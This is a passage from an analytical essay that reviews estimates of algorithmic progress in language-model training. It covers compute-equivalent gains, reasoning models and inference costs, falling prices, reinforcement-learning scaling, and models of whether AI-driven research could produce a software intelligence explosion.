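| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |

The median across all the levels is 16× a year. An average on a logarithmic scale, with weights that Scher chose by judgment, is 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. Without the level of 45, that average would fall to about 25×, so the median is the safer number. Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other studies, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

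These lines are less independent than they look. A model that reaches 50 has also reached 30, so a model trained with unusually little compute can pull down several lines at once. The lines for 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 all end with a model released on September 10, 2025. Picking the model with the lowest compute estimate also favours models whose compute was underestimated. If the estimates are noisy, the lowest one so far can fall but not rise as more models come out, even if methods don't improve. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few entries that Scher later judged to be wrong.

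A comparison within one company is easier to trust. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher with about 7.8×10^23 FLOP. That is 11 times less compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 47× a year. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning, since the newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the tests. But Scher found the two models' base versions, from before post-training, very close in ability, so the newer model probably needed much less compute for pretraining as well.

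### One month or five years

Comparing models released close together can produce absurd estimates of annual progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that naively extrapolating this difference over a year gives an improvement by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The comparison actually shows that two companies differed in efficiency that summer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size.

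Scher's level of 45 has a similar problem. Grok 3 reached it first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. A critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the two models explain only part of the result.

Anson Ho's article for Epoch AI gives a less extreme example. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The scores of other GPT models show how much extra compute the same improvement would once have taken, which implies algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year. Over a little more than five years, the total gain is between 40× and 4,000×.

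The long interval makes this estimate much less sensitive to errors in the compute figures. If one of those figures were wrong by a factor of five, the yearly rate would change by a factor of only about 1.4. In a comparison of models one month apart, the same error would change the rate by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The estimate still relies on a single pair of models and a single benchmark.

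### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher calls the 16× to 60× range "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once some model already has it. This rate helps estimate how soon smaller companies, or criminals, could afford to train a model with a dangerous ability. Forecasting when that ability will first appear requires the frontier rate, which is how quickly better methods would improve the most capable models at a given level of compute.

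Catching up is in some ways easier than leading, because once a company has shown that something works, others know it is worth trying and can copy the method or train on the leading model's output (including by distillation). Epoch AI thinks copying and distillation mainly help a company with little compute catch up, and that the only efficiency gains that could put it ahead are those from inventing better methods. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP and speculatively guesses 4×10^25 for o1, which would mean R1 used a tenth of the compute.

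The frontier rate may not be lower. If returns to extra compute diminish sharply for the most capable models, even a modest improvement in methods could have the same effect as an enormous increase in compute. Scher was unsure how sharply returns diminish when measured by benchmarks rather than loss.

The capability scale offers a rough check on whether 20× a year could also be the frontier rate. Combined with compute growth of 5× a year, that rate would make effective compute grow 100× a year. If k is 0.168, the best models would then gain 0.77 units a year, well above the 0.55 that Ho, Denain and colleagues observed. The predicted gain matches the observed one only if k is near 0.12, the value for Llama 3.1. So 20× looks high for the frontier, though k is too uncertain to rule it out.

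### Undisclosed and uncounted compute

All these estimates depend on knowing how much compute went into each model, which leading companies increasingly keep secret. According to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The missing figures could bias the estimates in either direction. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, in which case the estimated compute needed for that level starts too high and falls too fast. But if the missing closed models were the most efficient of their time, the data would leave out some real savings in compute.

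The usual count of training compute leaves out compute spent on teacher models and synthetic data, which also inflates these estimates. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pretraining budget, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. The usual count also omits reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main analysis because of this hidden compute. Scher included them, arguing that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. That choice makes sense for a measure of catching up.

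### Training aimed at the tests

Companies can also raise benchmark scores without making a model more useful in general. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks for which leading companies had published their own results with those for which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with company-published results, a gap equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference could be due to chance.

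Even if the 0.12 units of inflation are real, they affect the estimated rate of progress only if the inflation grew over time. At the average k, they correspond to a factor of two in compute. If all the inflation had built up within a single year, that year's 6× would fall to about 3× without it, but spread over several years it would matter little. The test would also miss training that improves scores on all kinds of benchmarks but does little for practical work. Ho thinks correcting for training aimed at benchmarks should lower the estimates only slightly, because models seem to carry over much of what they learn to other tasks.

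### Progress differs between benchmarks

The best evidence against a fast general rate comes from a study of open models by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. To estimate the score that a model with a given amount of pretraining compute could reach after good post-training, they fitted a curve that 98% of the models in one period scored below. They then checked how many models in the next period scored above it.

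Curves fitted to older models still held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, which test knowledge, science and general reasoning. New models kept beating the old limit by a clear margin only on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The group then tested 2,400 more models released up to March 2026, and mathematics was again the main exception. They found no clear sign that leaked test questions had inflated scores on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test, but couldn't rule out a small effect.

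If the compute needed for every ability fell 6× a year, all six curves should have moved. One possible reason for the conflict is that the main comparisons were between periods only about three months apart, when a modest shift is hard to see. Another is the choice of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and an average over many benchmarks can hide rapid progress on some and little on others.

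Even in mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that the limit rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute. This conflicts with the formula C = k ln F + b, which assumes that a better method has the same value at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test that assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares such estimates to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that capital and labour don't explain. It argues that such formulas are wrong because past progress has mostly favoured large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. The 6× estimate may therefore partly reflect growing compute.

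### Overall estimates in 2026

Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50× that covers most of this evidence. The February 2026 article also lists a lower estimate of 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×, from a statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Ho's figure is higher partly because it allows for post-training, about which companies disclose little. Ho acknowledged that much of the estimate is judgment.

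If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, algorithms would account for 59% of the growth in effective compute. At the two ends of Ho's interval, their share would be 30% and 71%. These calculations treat the 10× as the rate of progress at the frontier, although several of the estimates behind it measure how fast other models catch up to the frontier.

The newest capability data imply a somewhat lower figure. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On the 2025 scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart, depending on the version of Claude, so 14 points is roughly 0.5 to 0.6 units. Compute growth of 5× a year would account for 0.27 units of that, and the rest implies that algorithms improved by 3× to 7× a year. This rough conversion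 assumes that the k of Meta's 2023 and 2024 models still holds. With Llama 3.1's k alone, the result would be about 10× to 27×.

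## Reasoning models and compute spent on answering

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such models are hard to fit into a split between algorithms and training compute because they come from a new training method, but much of their advantage depends on using more compute for each answer. Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it writes, so a chain ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute. A count of training FLOP leaves out this inference compute.

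The new method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A common version compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

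At first, this stage took little money or compute compared with pretraining. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites Ege Erdil's estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on it for R1, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining for a related model, R1-Zero.

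### What reasoning training was worth

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Davidson and colleagues measured gains of this kind from techniques such as letting a model use tools, prompting it to work step by step, or having it write several answers and choosing the best. A single technique typically improved performance as much as a 5× to 30× increase in training compute, and fine-tuning a model to use one usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. But each technique helped mainly with particular tasks.

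Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT models would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating the GPT models' scores to their pretraining compute, used it to find the compute needed for o1's score, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The ratio was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The reasoning models in the study probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

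Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more informative because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Its gains over Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. With extended thinking off, it still had roughly half of its gain on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10× would be about 3.2× from training multiplied by 3.2× from longer thinking.

Even that division is imprecise, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor with extended thinking off. Turning it on multiplied the number by another 10 to 20, so the full gain took about 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. Ho and Berg also had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

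The curve for the GPT models probably makes the gain from reasoning look too small, because later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute.

The gain also depends heavily on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, showed little. This training works best on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Most benchmarks are of this kind, so an average over them probably overstates the gain for other work.

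### One score, two ways to pay for it

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, but GPT-5 is the stronger model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. If training compute and algorithms are the only two inputs, algorithms account for more than 100% of the improvement, because compute fell and so contributed negatively.

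Anthropic's recent models suggest that GPT-5 wasn't an isolated case. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

An invented example shows what the usual count omits. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, uses 1,000 tokens per answer. Its developer can reach a higher score in two ways:

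- Train a new model by the same method with ten times the compute, which means about 316 billion parameters and 6.3 trillion tokens.
- Give the existing model reasoning training, at 5% of its original training compute, and let it use 10,000 tokens per answer.

The reasoning model is smaller, so each of its answers takes only about three times as much compute as one from the new, larger model. The table gives total FLOP.

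| What the developer counts | Larger model | Reasoning model | Saving from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 1.2×10^25 | 1.3×10^24 | 9.5× |
| Training and 1 billion answers | 1.3×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 | 3.9× |
| Training and 10 billion answers | 1.8×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 | 0.86× |

The two totals are equal at about 8 billion answers, which 100 million users asking three questions a day would reach in under a month. After that, a company with a popular chatbot would use more compute overall with the reasoning method than without it, even though the method counts as a 9.5× gain when only training compute is measured.

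It is also unclear how much credit longer answers should get. Suppose that reasoning training alone is worth 3.2×, that longer answers then add another 3.2×, and that the original model would gain nothing from longer answers. If the training is counted first, each gets half the credit. If the longer answers are counted first, they add nothing and the training gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for ImageNet, gives 75% to the training method and 25% to the extra compute per answer.

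Developers can also do the opposite and spend more compute on training so that each answer takes less. They can train a small model on far more text than the best balance of model size and data requires, or distil a large model into a small one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

### What falling prices include

Prices can bring the cost of answering into the comparison. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for them between April 2024 and November 2025. This matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per question. They then fitted

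ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × year

where performance is the benchmark score in log-odds. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in the price of a fixed score.

Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on the mock mathematics competition. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the group looked only at open models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. Their prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both tests, or about 3.2 after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

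The hardware adjustment seems slightly too large. The group divided by 1.43, which would be correct if the cost of a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year. But the source it cites reports that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, so the divisor should be 1.3 and the result about 3.5×.

The choice of models matters more. When the group included every open model, the adjusted figure on GPQA Diamond was 0.85× a year (90% interval 0.4× to 1.7×), meaning that the price rose slightly. The researchers reason that many models are built for speed or for other tasks, so the cheapest ones are a better guide to what is possible. That is sensible, but the restricted sample includes only models that were cheaper or better than those before them, so some of the decline probably comes from how the models were selected.

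Other estimates combine different sets of causes. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token fell 9× to 900× a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 3,208 models and found that the price per token at constant quality fell by only 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1×.

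| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Longer answers counted? | Cheaper hardware and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | 9× to 900× | No | Included |
| Roodman and Bye, cheapest model | 13× | Yes | Included |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, open models | about 3× | Yes | Hardware removed, competition mostly removed |
| Zhu, whole market, per token | 2.1× | No | Included |

Roodman and Bye's 13× therefore includes more than algorithmic progress. Removing a 30% yearly hardware gain would leave 10×, which still includes the effects of competition and any willingness of AI companies to sell at a loss, as a reader of their article pointed out. The timing of price declines suggests that competition matters, since the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75× a year at first but only 4.7× a year two years later. Companies may charge a premium for an ability that nobody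 else offers and lose it when rivals catch up. In one case, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, or more than 80× a year.

Tadepalli treats the adjusted figure of about 3× as agreeing with the similar rate for pretraining. The agreement is weaker than it looks because Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress, and part of their 3× may therefore reflect inference compute that developers saved by using more compute for training.

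Reaching a fixed level of ability is getting cheaper, but the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year in the same study. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed roughly halved the yearly improvement among the most cost-efficient models. On the mathematics test, it reduced the improvement by only about 15%, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved the models' mathematics without making their answers more expensive. Zhu similarly found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

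Faults in benchmarks also affect price indices. When Zhu dropped the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

### Does the gain from reinforcement learning depend on scale?

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on this question. They described the share of problems a model solves, R, after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute by

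R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours of one run closely predicted the result at 100,000.

Some changes in method only made training more efficient, while others raised the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers, for example, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The compute-equivalent gain from a higher ceiling has no fixed value. If two methods share the same R₀, B and C_mid but have ceilings A and A′, solving the formula for C gives

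gain = ((A′ − R) / (A − R))^(1/B)

With B = 2, close to what the group measured for its best recipe, the gain from more precise numbers would be 1.3× at a solve rate of 40%, 2.3× at 50% and 4.4× at 51.5%. Above 52%, the old method can't match the new one with any amount of compute. High accuracy thresholds on ImageNet present the same difficulty.

Small tests can mislead here too. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final result, and large batches of problems overtook small ones only later in training. Khatri and colleagues think researchers can still identify the better method by fitting the curve to early results and extrapolating. Some of the gains overlap, though. Once the group had combined its best choices, undoing the precision fix made little difference to its main 8-billion-parameter model.

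Later work gives reasons to distrust ceilings estimated from short runs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that the curve flattens only after very long training. For shorter runs they used a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived both shapes as approximations of one process in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, and found that how well each predicts later results depends on the training problems and the test. A line and a curve that are close early on can imply very different gains at a hundred times the compute.

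There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning works better on models with more pretraining. Shen and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it. More pretraining also made them improve faster, and a billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since a model can't learn from a problem it never solves.

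For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the share of compute best spent on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. Extra pretraining was the better use of compute until the model was good enough to benefit from reinforcement learning.

Khatri and colleagues found something similar with language models: a larger mixture-of-experts model did better than their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, although the two also differed in design and pretraining. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models learned more efficiently, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but that the advantage showed signs of levelling off. So the 10× that Ho and Berg measured probably wouldn't have applied to a model the size of GPT-2, and reasoning training looks like another scale-dependent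 innovation, at least up to the sizes tested.

In some cases, reinforcement learning mainly reduces the need for repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics often raised the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The original model could already find those answers, but only rarely. A planning task called BoxNet was one exception. The share solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. When the original model can find the answer and a program can recognise it, training helps partly by saving inference compute.

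The early gains also came when reinforcement learning used very little compute. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If a model's reinforcement learning compute starts at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, one tenfold increase raises it to 37.5%, and a second raises it to 3.75 times pretraining compute. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

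### The steeper trend since 2024

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Growth in METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete also sped up by 40% in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

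In a formula that counts only training compute, nearly all of this change appears as algorithmic progress. The earlier rough conversion, which gave algorithmic progress of 3× to 7× a year for a rise of 14 points a year, gives only about 1.1× to 1.4× for a rise of 8 points. Some of that apparent jump must come from the extra compute that reasoning models use on each answer.

OpenAI's pretraining losses support the view that post-training and longer answers caused the change, because they didn't start falling faster until early 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before March 2026, but presents this as the default explanation rather than an established fact.

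The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled, which put it so far ahead that its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later.

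METR prefers a different explanation for Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3× to 3×, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI systems doing AI research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. In that case, model size would explain part of the gain.

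The two companies' accelerations were similar, which favours nostalgebraist's account, because coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's. But Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, months before its trend changed, so the account can be right only if the company greatly expanded reinforcement learning later that year. Outsiders don't know how much compute Anthropic used for this. Both explanations could also be true, since coding agents could have helped Anthropic's staff build the problems and software that large-scale reinforcement learning requires.

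## What a company's own comparison says about progress with fixed compute

If AI systems are already speeding up AI research, as METR thinks, better methods could let the same chips do more AI research, which would lead to still better methods. Progress that keeps accelerating like this without any growth in compute is called a software intelligence explosion. To judge how likely one is, forecasters need to know how fast methods would improve if compute stayed fixed. But nearly all estimates of algorithmic progress come from years in which compute grew several-fold.

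### New methods at last year's scale

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how an AI company could remove the effect of growing compute. Suppose the company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 trains a successor with new methods and 3×10^25 FLOP. It can use a scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute those methods would need to match the successor. It can also train a smaller model with the new methods and only 10^25 FLOP, and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that model.

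| What the company measures | Compute used with 2026 methods | Compute the 2025 methods would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual 2026 model | 3×10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3× |
| A model trained at 2025's scale | 10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 2.5× |

A company would naturally make the first comparison, and Davidson guesses that this explains rumours of efficiency gains of 10× a year. But part of the 3.3× gain exists only because the company tripled its compute and the new methods work better at larger scale. If its compute had stayed fixed, the company would have had to use the same methods at 10^25 FLOP, where the gain is 2.5×. The right figure for forecasting progress without new hardware is therefore 2.5×.

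In this example, the gain grows 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, which is a fairly strong dependence on scale. By Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain from mixture-of-experts grows by only about a quarter for each tenfold increase, and at that rate the second figure would be 3.0×. If the new methods depended on scale as strongly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does, the second figure would be 2.2×. The company would also have to tune the new methods for the smaller run, or it would exaggerate the effect of scale.

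### The threshold for acceleration

Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

Both growth rates are logarithmic, so r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, those chips can do twice as much research. If r is above 1, that extra research more than doubles efficiency again, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than research grows.

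In the simplest version of the model, efficiency depends only on the total research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 11% less time than the one before if r = 1.2, and about 19% more if r = 0.8. The eleventh doubling would take about a third as long as the first if r = 1.2, and nearly six times as long if r = 0.8.

A modest correction can therefore change the forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research input has been tripling each year. With Davidson's invented gains, that gives r = 1.10 for the first comparison and r = 0.83 for the second, so the same company would forecast an explosion or a slowdown depending on which model it measured.

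### Is the correction small or large?

Davidson thinks scale dependence counts only slightly against an explosion, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, which gives compute less time to grow between comparisons. In the example, a single yearly comparison inflates the gain by a third. If the company made four comparisons a year, each would cover a quarter of the new methods and a quarter of the growth in compute (on a logarithmic scale). The total inflation for the year would be only about 7%.

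The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest a much larger correction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises them as progress of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. If research input triples each year, those rates give r = 0.37 and r = 0.83. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also thinks scale dependence may explain much of the measured gain, but he considers the estimates in some earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion too conservative.

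These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different comparisons. Gundlach's group measured later methods against an LSTM from 2017, so the transformer's growing advantage counted as progress. A company that compares its 2026 methods with its 2025 methods is using transformers in both cases, so that growth doesn't count.

Another of Davidson's invented examples shows how much a long gap between discovery and measurement can matter. In it, mixture-of-experts is worth 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25. A company discovers it when training runs use 10^22 FLOP, but measures its value only when they use 10^25, and gets 4×. Davidson contrasts this with 1.1× at fixed compute. That exaggerates the difference, because a straight line between the two points on logarithmic axes gives about 1.8× at 10^22 FLOP.

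Davidson is therefore probably right about frequent comparisons between recent models, but it is only a guess that companies measure progress this way. He asks them to publish the data needed to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly asks for efficiency estimates at several scales.

Frequent comparisons show how much a method helped soon after a company found it, but not whether the company would have found it without increasing its compute, which is harder to determine.

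### Methods that need more compute to be useful

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms can then raise capability indefinitely on the same chips. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, in arbitrary units, so that C is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles C to 10,000. Raising A further, to 200 or well beyond, leaves capability at 10,000 until the developer gets more compute, because there isn't enough to make use of the better algorithms.

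In that case, the usual way of measuring progress would be badly misleading. Researchers estimate A by dividing capability by compute, but once A exceeds T, the result is T. Measured algorithmic efficiency would then grow as fast as compute, even if nobody had a new idea.

The appendix also gives a reason progress might continue with fixed compute. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because compute was growing. They had little incentive to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, and they couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing for a long time, people or AI systems might look for better ways to use small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

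The NanoGPT speedrun gives mixed evidence about progress with fixed compute. Contestants cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 28 at one small scale, but mostly with borrowed ideas. In METR's test, published in July 2026, AI agents ran out of improvements much sooner than people did, and the agents' results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

### Two attempts to estimate the feedback

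Tadepalli argues that a software intelligence explosion needs two kinds of fast progress. AI systems have to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the remaining human work will limit the overall pace. They also have to produce more research per unit of compute on the tasks they can already do, because otherwise automation only divides the same chips among more tasks.

Each kind of progress has its own r, and both values have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5×) by growth in research staff of 0.86 (about 2.4×). The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Published central estimates of similar ratios range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

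The automation estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. He also attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software rather than compute. Together, these figures give a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

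Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. Tadepalli says this isn't a 49% probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more useful for showing what matters most. Efficiency was the weaker of the two kinds of progress in 80% of them. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

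Efficiency here means how little compute a trained model needs to do a research task. Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would slow progress. Some past efficiency gains also came from using more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for each answer, and a company with fixed compute could do less of this. If fixed compute reduced efficiency growth by a quarter, Tadepalli's central estimate of the return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8. Judging by the published interval, the efficiency condition would then hold in roughly a third of the simulations instead of 56%.

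*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead estimates how much each improvement in AI must help research for progress to sustain itself. It assumes that r is 1 and estimates that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7) raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. Each extra point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The current effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The paper considers that figure very likely too high, but even if it were right, each point would have raised productivity by only 9%. The effect seems to be growing, though, so the paper doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

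The 15% threshold also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in compute does. If scale dependence reduced r by a quarter, the threshold would rise to about 20%.

### Experiments need compute too

Researchers have to run experiments to find new methods, even methods that would work well with existing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A halt in compute growth would therefore affect the search for new methods as well as their use.

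Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is compute for experiments, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. For example, if λ/β is 0.95 and compute for experiments grows 4× a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.7× a year. If compute grows only 2× a year, efficiency grows 1.9×. If compute stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency falls towards zero.

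Slower growth in compute therefore reduces both the size of training runs and the rate at which methods improve. If training and experiment compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Treating human researchers as a separate input changes the reduction only from 50% to about 45%.

OpenAI's own spending projections imply slower compute growth from about 2028. When the model uses these projections, AI systems reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. In the model, the slowdown delays an 80% success rate on these tasks by seven years.

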